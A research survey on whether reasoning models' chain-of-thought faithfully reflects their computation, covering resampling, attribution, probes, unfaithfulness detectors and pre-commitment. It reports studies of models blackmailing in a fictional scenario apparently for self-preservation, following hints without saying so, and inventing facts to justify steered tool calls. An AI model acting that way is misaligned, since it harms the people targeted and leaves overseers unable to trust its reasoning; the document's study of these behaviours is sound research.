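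Resampling works like a randomised experiment because the model picks each sentence partly by chance, and that choice affects later forward passes only through the text. If the answers differ depending on the sentence, the sentence caused the difference.

The method takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 200 sentences needs 20,000 continuations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict the results from activations instead. Another option is to spread the sampling over many traces. To study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified were among the most common that pushed the model towards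 rejection.

#### When the content comes back

Removing a sentence has little effect if the model writes the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the content no longer reappears, and define the sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. They measure the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears.

They applied this to four open-weight reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points, so these sentences did little to produce the blackmail. The experiment changed only the models' text, so an internal state related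 to self-preservation might still have influenced the choice.

Sentences that set out a plan had more effect, but the measure itself may account for part of this, because a trace that never mentions anything like a threatening email is unlikely to end in one. Selecting continuations by what they contain later also makes the method less like a randomised experiment, since the later text can reflect a decision the model has already made.

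Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces changed the outcome very little. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten edit may therefore have little effect because it fits the trace badly, even if the written reasoning does influence the outcome.

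### A sentence that reads as important but changes nothing

An invented example shows how these tests can give different results. A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and a model has to work out when it arrives. It writes four sentences:

1. I need to add 2 hours 35 minutes to 9:40.
2. Adding the 2 hours gives 11:40.
3. The crucial step is the carry: 40 + 35 = 75 minutes, or 1 hour 15 minutes.
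4. The train arrives at 12:15.

If a researcher deletes sentence 3, which most readers would pick as the most important, the model still answers 12:15 because it can copy the time from sentence 4. Deleting sentence 1 or 2 instead would give the same result, so this test reveals little about any of these three sentences.

A better test deletes sentences 3 and 4 and lets the model continue. Suppose 98 of 100 continuations end with 12:15, the same number as when sentence 3 is kept. Sentence 3 then has no measurable effect on the answer. But suppose 80 of the continuations without it describe the carry in other words. Their success shows only that the model would have written this step anyway. The other 20 go straight from 11:40 to the arrival time. If 19 of them are right, the model can usually do the addition without writing the carry down. If all 100 had described the carry, the effect would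 still be zero, but we could not tell whether the model needs to write it down.

Sentence 3 could still be an accurate description, because the model may have calculated 75 minutes internally in every run and written it down in only some of them. A researcher could test this by training a probe to detect the number of minutes in the model's internal state, then changing that state in the runs that skip the carry and checking whether the arrival time changes to match.

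### Attribution within a fixed trace

Resampling shows how a sentence changes the range of answers a model might give. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method for identifying which earlier sentences in a single trace led to a later one, without generating new text.

AttriCoT divides the question and the trace into units, such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the remaining text through the model, and records the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit. It then fits a linear model for each unit t:

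average log probability of t = γₜ + Σᵢ βᵢₜ xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the earlier unit i is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient βᵢₜ is the influence of i on t. With single removals and no penalty on the coefficients, it is just the drop in t's score when i is missing. In the train example, sentence 4 might have an average log probability of −0.10 with the full trace and −0.35 without sentence 3, for an influence of 0.25. Sentence 3 would then make the wording of sentence 4 more probable even though it doesn't change the answer.

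A single forward pass scores all the remaining units, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of units. A five-sentence question with a 200-sentence trace needs 205 passes, plus one for the original text. AttriCoT treats the model as a black box that returns token probabilities.

Bogdan and colleagues offer a method for the same task that examines the model's internal computation. They leave the text intact, stop later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measure how the predictions for each later sentence change. In the hexadecimal example, this linked sentence 12, which proposes rechecking the 20-bit answer, to sentence 43, which points out a conflict with 19, and to sentence 66, which explains the mistake. The researchers warn that blocking attention makes the model process unnatural activations.

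Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with their version of this masking method and with rankings written by language models. They used four open-weight reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500), general and scientific knowledge (MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond), and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). For each target unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those that a method ranked highest, and measured how far the target's log probability fell.

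AttriCoT produced a larger fall than masking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, its score was 3% to 19% higher than that of the better masking variant, and 41% to 131% higher than that of the best language model ranking. The comparison favours AttriCoT somewhat, because the test measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Wei and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation and alters attention weights in a single layer, but it reached only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's score on GSM8K. Using a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a better attribution.

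The train example shows the weakness of removing one unit while leaving the later text intact. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that such removals typically change the final answer very little. It instead uses integrated gradients, which add up derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one. *DeltaTrace* (2026) measures how masking parts of the context changes the probability of a fixed response, then passes this difference back through the network to divide it among the masked tokens. The contributions can be positive or negative and add up to the total change, so a researcher can sum them over a sentence. In tests of finding a relevant passage in a long text, DeltaTrace's recall was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than that of FlashTrace, an earlier method.

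### Judged and actual importance

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a step reveals how much it matters. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = chance of the final answer after the step − chance of it before the step

The final answer here is the one the model gave in the original trace, whether right or wrong. In one geometry problem, two steps suggested that the model might have made a mistake. The first proposed checking the problem setup and changed nothing. The second identified a possible error in the coordinates of a particular point, which were in fact wrong, and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

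Du and colleagues estimated each chance from 50 continuations. For a chance near one half, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

which is as large as the smallest effect they wanted to detect. They therefore looked for lasting shifts across many neighbouring steps instead of testing each step separately. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance by more than 0.1. In mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B answered with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps met this standard.

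The researchers then asked language models to rate the importance of each step from the text. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, and estimated how high a perfect judge could score given the noise in the labels. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance but reached only about a ninth of that ceiling. Fine-tuning models for the task raised scores to 0.28–0.30 on traces with wrong answers, about half the ceiling, but scores on traces with correct answers were only 0.065–0.10, or 10% to 20% of the ceiling. The higher scores may partly reflect an easy cue, because the consequential step in a wrong trace is often the one that states the answer.

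A step with zero advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that reliably evaluates a logical expression piece by piece. Each step may be necessary, but none changes the chance of success because the model was always going to write it.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, use a definition closer to necessity. They looked for a small set of steps that still let the model reach the correct answer in at least four of five attempts, and that the model was reasonably likely to write. They used mathematics problems that five open-weight reasoning models usually failed without written reasoning, and removed steps one by one in an order set by gradients, by Gemini 2.5 Pro or at random. These are the shares of steps that remained, across models and datasets:

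| Order of removal | Steps remaining |
|---|---|
| Gradients inside the model | 18% to 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 31% to 43% |
| Random | 22% to 33% |

The gradient order beat the random one in nine of ten comparisons, and Gemini's order lost to it in all ten. But the random order did almost as well as the gradient order, which suggests that many different sets of steps are sufficient. The model may therefore have used a step even if one such set leaves it out.

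Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones using the activations at each step. The probes were at least 80% accurate and Gemini at most 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The labels came from the gradient method, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels to check that the result wasn't circular. These accuracies are for a balanced test set. If only 1.8% of steps were important, as Du and colleagues found, a probe that was right 80% of the time on both kinds of step would wrongly flag about 14 removable steps for every important step it found.

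Activations contain more information about importance than a prompted judge can extract from the text. The researchers conclude that activations contain more than the text itself does, but activations are calculated from the text. Probes also worked well when they read one model's activations to predict the labels for another model's traces. The text must therefore contain much of this information in some form, even if a reader can't see it.

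### Influences that the text leaves out

Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They gave multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and included a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

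Copying more of the trace led the model to give the hinted answer more often. The effect usually built up gradually instead of appearing at one sentence. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so the hint may also have made it reconsider less. In these cases, the written reasoning influenced the answer but left out why it favored the hinted one.

In other cases, the written reasoning has little effect on the answer when the prompt contains a hint. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of its traces without a hint, but in only 15% when a hint suggested the verdict.

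#### Comparing attribution graphs with written sentences

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect misleading traces by comparing them with the model's internal computation. Their tool, CIE-Scorer, works on Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the text that follows.
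2. It builds a small attribution graph around those tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into one vector.
3. It makes a second vector from the average of the sentence's activations at layer 15, to represent the written content.
4. It links the sentences of the trace into two networks, one from each kind of vector, and calculates how badly the networks match.

Tracing only selected tokens used about half the peak memory of an earlier method, which ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

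CIE-Scorer matched human annotators' labels of "faithful" or "unfaithful" on 69% to 78% of the test traces, depending on the dataset, while a language model judge that read the text matched them on 53% to 74%. Across the full benchmark, which also includes traces from other models, 60% to 77% of traces are labelled faithful, so always answering "faithful" might be about as accurate as CIE-Scorer. Its F1 scores of 61% to 80% are better evidence, because F1 combines precision and recall and would be zero for a detector that never reported an unfaithful trace.

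A large mismatch doesn't directly show that the text misreports the computation. Training uses the annotators' labels to reduce the mismatch score s for faithful traces and to raise it to at least a margin m for unfaithful ones:

loss = (1 − y)s + y max(0, m − s), with y = 1 for an unfaithful trace

The score is therefore a learned predictor of the annotators' judgement, and the annotators could not see the model's computation either. The vectors for the written content also come from the model's activations, so the tool compares two descriptions that both come from inside the model.

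#### Following lens readings over a trace

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to whole traces. It divides each trace into five equal stages and, for each layer, averages the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. It then translates the words of the trace into the same lens directions and follows the internal and written content over time. The two followed more similar paths in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

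The VERITAS detector is a logistic regression trained on how strongly certain lens directions appear and change across layers and stages, rather than directly on this comparison. VERITAS selects the directions of words that distinguish faithful traces from unfaithful ones, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the strongest other methods. Guessing would score 0.5.

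However, many of the traces came from other models, and Qwen and Llama only read them. For those traces, the activations show how Qwen and Llama process the text, not how the original model produced it. The detector may be picking up differences in style. The natural way to check this would be to train a classifier on the words of the traces, but the main comparison doesn't include one, though it does include small language models as judges.

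Even with the right model, a mismatch between the lens and the trace supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a lens shows "professor" in the middle layers while the trace covers only the evidence. The hint is then decodable and missing from the trace, but it may not have affected the answer. The reverse case, where the trace contains a calculation that the lens doesn't show, is weaker evidence because a lens misses some of what a model computes.

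### Ablating the activations of a step

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers depend on the internal states of influential steps. For each trace from two Qwen3-4B models, the researchers multiplied activations by gradients to estimate how much each step influenced the answer, and picked the two highest-scoring steps. They set the layer-18 activations at one of these steps to zero and let the model continue from the end of the trace. As a control, they did the same to another step at a similar position.

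The comparison was possible in 488 cases, and accuracy did not differ in 86% of them. In the other 70, ablating the influential steps lowered accuracy more in 33 cases and less in 37. There was therefore no evidence that the gradient scores identified the steps that mattered most, and Singh and colleagues make no claim about which steps the answers depend on.

The design makes an effect hard to detect. The model could still read the result in the rest of the trace, which included the step that stated the answer. Layers up to 18 had also processed the ablated step normally, and later tokens could still attend to what those layers had stored. A more sensitive experiment would cut the trace off right after the ablated step and have the model write the rest. It would also test several layers and use a control step of the same kind, such as another calculation.

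## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Deleting a step from a chain of thought often leaves the answer unchanged, possibly because the model had fixed its answer before it wrote the step. In the extreme case, called pre-commitment, the model fixes its answer before writing any of the reasoning that appears to derive it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a related pattern they call performative reasoning, in which the model becomes confident of an answer internally but keeps writing as if it were still working the problem out.

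Researchers look for either pattern by comparing how early they can predict the final answer from the model's internal state with how early they can predict it from the text.

### Early answers in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Boppana and colleagues studied the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. At points throughout each trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

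- An attention probe read the activations up to that point.
- A forced answer came from cutting the reasoning off and making the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer if the text had indicated one. Otherwise it could decline.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers summarised this by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and measuring how much the slopes differed, averaged over the trace:

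| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near 0 means extra text improved both methods at about the same rate. The numbers are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that 42% of R1's reasoning was performative. Easy and hard questions differ much more in R1 than in GPT-OSS.

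Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU-Redux, probes applied early in the reasoning of R1 and the smaller models distilled from it were generally more accurate for larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which had it name an answer only if the text had indicated one. The probe and the forced-answer method always produced an answer. If a model starts with a good guess and doesn't mention it, the gap will be large whether or not the model is committed to that guess.

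#### Backtracking and confidence

The monitor also marked the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that level. These traces contained 0.020 of the marked moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The moments were therefore more common when R1's answer was harder to predict, but they also occurred in the most predictable traces.

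It was less clear whether these moments coincided with changes in the model's internal answer. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other steps. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written change of direction tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. A "wait" in the text is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that its internal answer is changing at that sentence.

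In one trace, the text and the probe's reading did change together. R1 had to predict the output of a Python 3 statement, and at first it favoured the answer that fits Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%, but the answer was not yet settled. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's reading switched.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop reasoning early. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. The paper's summary gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The later text therefore improved the answer on only a few questions.

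### Predictions made before the first word

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* looks for the answer at the last token before the reasoning starts, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". It covers five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of at most 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. A difference-of-means probe at that token predicted the answer each model would eventually give.

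The researchers also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with a misleading version that pointed to the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
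| Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, which was also the task where written reasoning helped accuracy most. It was almost perfect on anachronisms, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers. The paper describes these answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them.

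To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length, and the difference was largest in the larger models. With random directions, the flip rate levelled off at around 50%, as expected if the disruption makes the model choose at random between two options.

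Some of the steered reasoning looked like rationalisation. One model justified calling a sentence plausible by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other responses stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In a random sample of 200 responses, a judge model found only false supporting claims in 47, only conclusions that didn't follow in 40, and both faults in 108. More than half of the sample therefore contained generally broken reasoning rather than a coherent defence of a chosen answer.

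The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". A cleaner test would change only the activation at the colon. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model in the paper, steering hardly changed the answers more than random directions did, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. The paper suggests that in reasoning models the answer depends more on the written tokens.

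#### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success steering reasoning models. The models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to decide whether to call an external tool such as a weather service. Just before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and later recovered. The probe's early predictions matched its predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

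The prompt may explain some of this. In the When2Call benchmark, the list of available tools can be empty, and anyone reading such a prompt could predict that the model won't call a tool.

Steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. As a control, the researchers steered along a direction from an unrelated task that separates true from false statements, and no decisions changed. The first direction is therefore specific to tool calls, but this steering also ran throughout the reasoning.

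Steering had a larger effect when the model reasoned. At the strongest setting on When2Call, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the cases where it had previously declined with reasoning on, but in only 29% with reasoning off. The steered text probably contributed to the decision, since the gap should have been smaller if steering had only overwritten a decision made before the reasoning. However, steering also had more tokens to act on when the model reasoned, which could account for some of the gap.

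Two judge models compared the original and steered responses. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the responses that steering had changed to a tool call. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or intentions to justify the call. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool adjusted the volume. The model originally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it set the volume to 100.

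### Answers that follow a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called a response "motivated" if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, "aligned" if the model would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if the model kept its original answer despite the hint. They left out traces that mentioned the hint.

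A non-linear probe applied before any reasoning was written predicted which responses would be motivated, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned responses, this probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which was given the whole reasoning trace. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

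These results show that researchers can partly predict when a hint will change the model's answer. Such predictions could work even if the model hadn't adopted the hinted answer at the start, because the probe may be detecting the model's uncertainty about the question. Hints changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, for example.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with a hint attributed to an expert, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But a probe at the end of the reasoning could often identify the hinted option from the activations even when the model had rejected it.

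### Decisions that become readable late

Some decisions are hard to predict until the reasoning is nearly over. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the decision and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and had an AUROC of 0.631.

The probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning began. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, it still scored between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the text baseline. It reached 0.976 at the end, but the reasoning may have stated its conclusion by then, so that score could partly come from the text the model had just written. The earlier scores are more informative, and they provide no evidence that the answer was settled at the start and the reasoning only explained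 it.

The same kind of probe could detect an early decision when there was one. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997.

However, the original model may not have had a useful early guess. With reasoning switched off, it spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. The late rise was also measured on only 196 short, reconstructed conversations. On complete conversations, the probe detected a modest early signal beyond what the text provided.

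Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, also found that the answer became predictable late, in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, their probe predicted the model's final option with 29.4% accuracy a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 91.5% at the end. Always choosing the most common option would have given 26.7% at the quarter mark. Their probe read only a 64-token window, unlike those in *Reasoning Theater*, and their model was far smaller, so the two results don't contradict each other.

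### Harder tasks depend more on the text

If a model has settled its answer, an error in its reasoning shouldn't change that answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a collection of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). These are the shares of continuations in which the error carried through to a wrong answer:

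| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on tasks that were harder for the model. The kind of error introduced explains little of this difference. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in Gemma's solutions, the error carried through in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

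The figure for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole is probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Even 24% is higher than the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

The low rates on easy problems are consistent with pre-commitment, but they don't establish it. The question is still in the model's context, so the model may ignore the corrupted step and work out the answer again. The distilled reasoning model may have low rates because it learned during training to check its work. Both explanations involve reasoning after the error.

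### Why an early match doesn't show an early decision

Suppose a model's immediate guess is right on 70% of questions, and its answer after reasoning is right on 95%. The two answers have to agree fairly often:

lowest possible agreement = 0.70 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.65

highest possible agreement = 1 − (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.75

The guess and the final answer agree on at least 65% of questions, because 30% of the guesses and 5% of the final answers are wrong, and both are right on the rest even if these errors never fall on the same question. They agree on at most 75%, because both can be right on at most 70% of questions and the model can make the same mistake both times on another 5%.

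These limits hold even if the model discards its guess and solves every problem from scratch. A probe that decodes the guess perfectly would therefore predict the final answer 65% to 75% of the time, even though the model had not committed to that guess. That is far above the 25% expected by chance with four options.

When a right guess survives the reasoning, that is only weak evidence that the model was committed to it, because the model would give the same answer if it had worked it out again. Wrong guesses are more useful. In this example, the model gets at most 5% of questions wrong after reasoning, so it must have corrected at least 25 of every 30 wrong guesses, which means it was not committed to those. To find out whether it was committed to any of the others, a researcher would need to see whether the model keeps a wrong guess when the reasoning points to the right answer.

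The same argument applies to the removal test in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which used only questions that the model had answered correctly with reasoning. If the model could also answer them correctly without reasoning, removing the reasoning would leave the answer unchanged even if the model had worked the answer out in full the first time.

The paper's best probes show more than this overlap between right answers. After reasoning, Gemma 2 9B got 87.8% of the anachronism questions right. A probe that always predicted the right answer, and so missed every mistake the model made, would have an AUROC of about 0.88 if the mistakes were split evenly between the two answers. The paper's probe reached 0.999, so it predicted nearly all the mistakes as well. The early state may have caused those mistakes, or the model may have had the wrong date for an invention and made the same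 mistake twice, first in its early state and again in its reasoning.

#### Whose confidence the probe measures

A probe's 90% confidence is a forecast of what the model will write. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated, so these forecasts should be right about nine times in ten. On an easy question, the forecast can be reliable simply because the model will almost certainly find the right answer. The 215 highly predictable traces could therefore include many in which R1 worked out the expected answer through its written reasoning.

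#### Reading the next word instead of the answer

A probe may also detect an option because the model is about to mention it. Han and colleagues tested this on artificial logic problems with several candidate answers. They took the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer.

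The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The second probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer to 85.7% one token before it. High accuracy just before the answer appears is therefore poor evidence that the answer was settled earlier.

An exploratory intervention gave a similar result. When the researchers patched in the activation from just before a different candidate, the model mentioned that candidate in 70% of cases. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

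The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with reasoning switched on and a probe that read the whole trace so far. At the better of two layers, the probe beat always guessing the most common option by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 points when predicting the next option the model would mention. On a subset of questions, it predicted the final answer with 73% accuracy before the text first mentioned that option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12% of the time. The next word therefore can't explain every early reading. But the model, task and probe all changed, so it is unclear what reversed the pattern.

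### Telling a guess from a leaning and a commitment

A guess is the answer a model would give if it had to stop now. It becomes a leaning if it makes the model more likely to end with that answer, even though further reasoning can still change it. A commitment survives further reasoning, including reasoning that points to a different answer. Each claim needs a different test:

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
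|---|---|---|
| Guess | Cut the reasoning off and force an answer | The forced answers are better than chance |
| Leaning | Change the early state once, then let the model reason normally | The final answer moves towards the new option more often than with control directions |
| Commitment | Continue from the same point many times, sometimes after inserting strong contrary reasoning | The early answer survives, even when it is wrong |

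The existing steering experiments nearly meet the test for a leaning, but steering continued while the model reasoned and answered. The anachronism results are evidence against commitment, because misleading text overturned so many answers.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment time in a way that researchers can apply before training a probe. It is the first point, before the answer appears in the text, at which the answer the model would give matches its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't later change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) likewise requires the right answer to persist at every later checkpoint. In its traces, the model's own answer usually became stable only near the end of the reasoning, although a probe could read parts of the calculation earlier.

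A model that has committed to an answer will keep it throughout a trace, but an answer can also persist because the model keeps reaching it again. The test with contrary reasoning is therefore still needed to distinguish the two cases.

#### A boundary partway through the reasoning

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, followed the forced answer through whole traces from three open-weight reasoning models. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If p₀ is the confidence with no reasoning and pₙ the confidence after all n sentences, a forced answer counts as a real guess only when its confidence exceeds the midpoint:

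τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

A guess above this threshold is a "mid-guess" if it differs from the final answer and a "final-guess" if it matches. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

For GPT-OSS 20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest in the same trace. The models therefore tended to reach their answers in one jump. Many traces also contained guesses partway through that the model later abandoned, even though it had given them an average probability of 0.69.

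The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in many Gemma 4 traces and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty in *Reasoning Theater*. The samples may explain some of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the strongest signs of performative reasoning.

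In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when nine open-weight models had reached the right answer internally. They counted a model as committed once the lens gave that answer a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. A probability just above 0.3 leaves most of the probability on other tokens, so many of these early readings may be guesses or leanings, although they report that the result was stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

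### Whether a settled answer makes the text useless

A settled answer may depend on everything the model wrote before settling it. Scalena and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the part before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

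| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary helped determine the answer. The later text mattered less, but altering half of its numbers still changed 28% of the answers. Later text can therefore change a model's answer even after it seems settled.

When the later text is undamaged, it often adds little to accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced steps written after the answer appeared to have stabilised, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They also found that the gap between when the answer stabilised internally and when it appeared in the text tended to be larger where reasoning improved accuracy more. So written reasoning can help a model reach the right answer while misleading readers about when the model reached it.

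Mendi and Bent found that the content of the written reasoning had a modest effect even on the model's decisions about when to speak. Any disruption to the reasoning pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time, so they compared reasoning cut off halfway with neutral filler. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the model's decisions closer than filler did to those it made with the full reasoning. Simply deleting the reasoning would have mixed this effect with the larger effect of disrupting the format.

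If a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning, the written reasoning can't be a record of how the model first reached that answer. It can still be a valid argument for the answer, and a reader can check its premises and logic without knowing what the model did internally.
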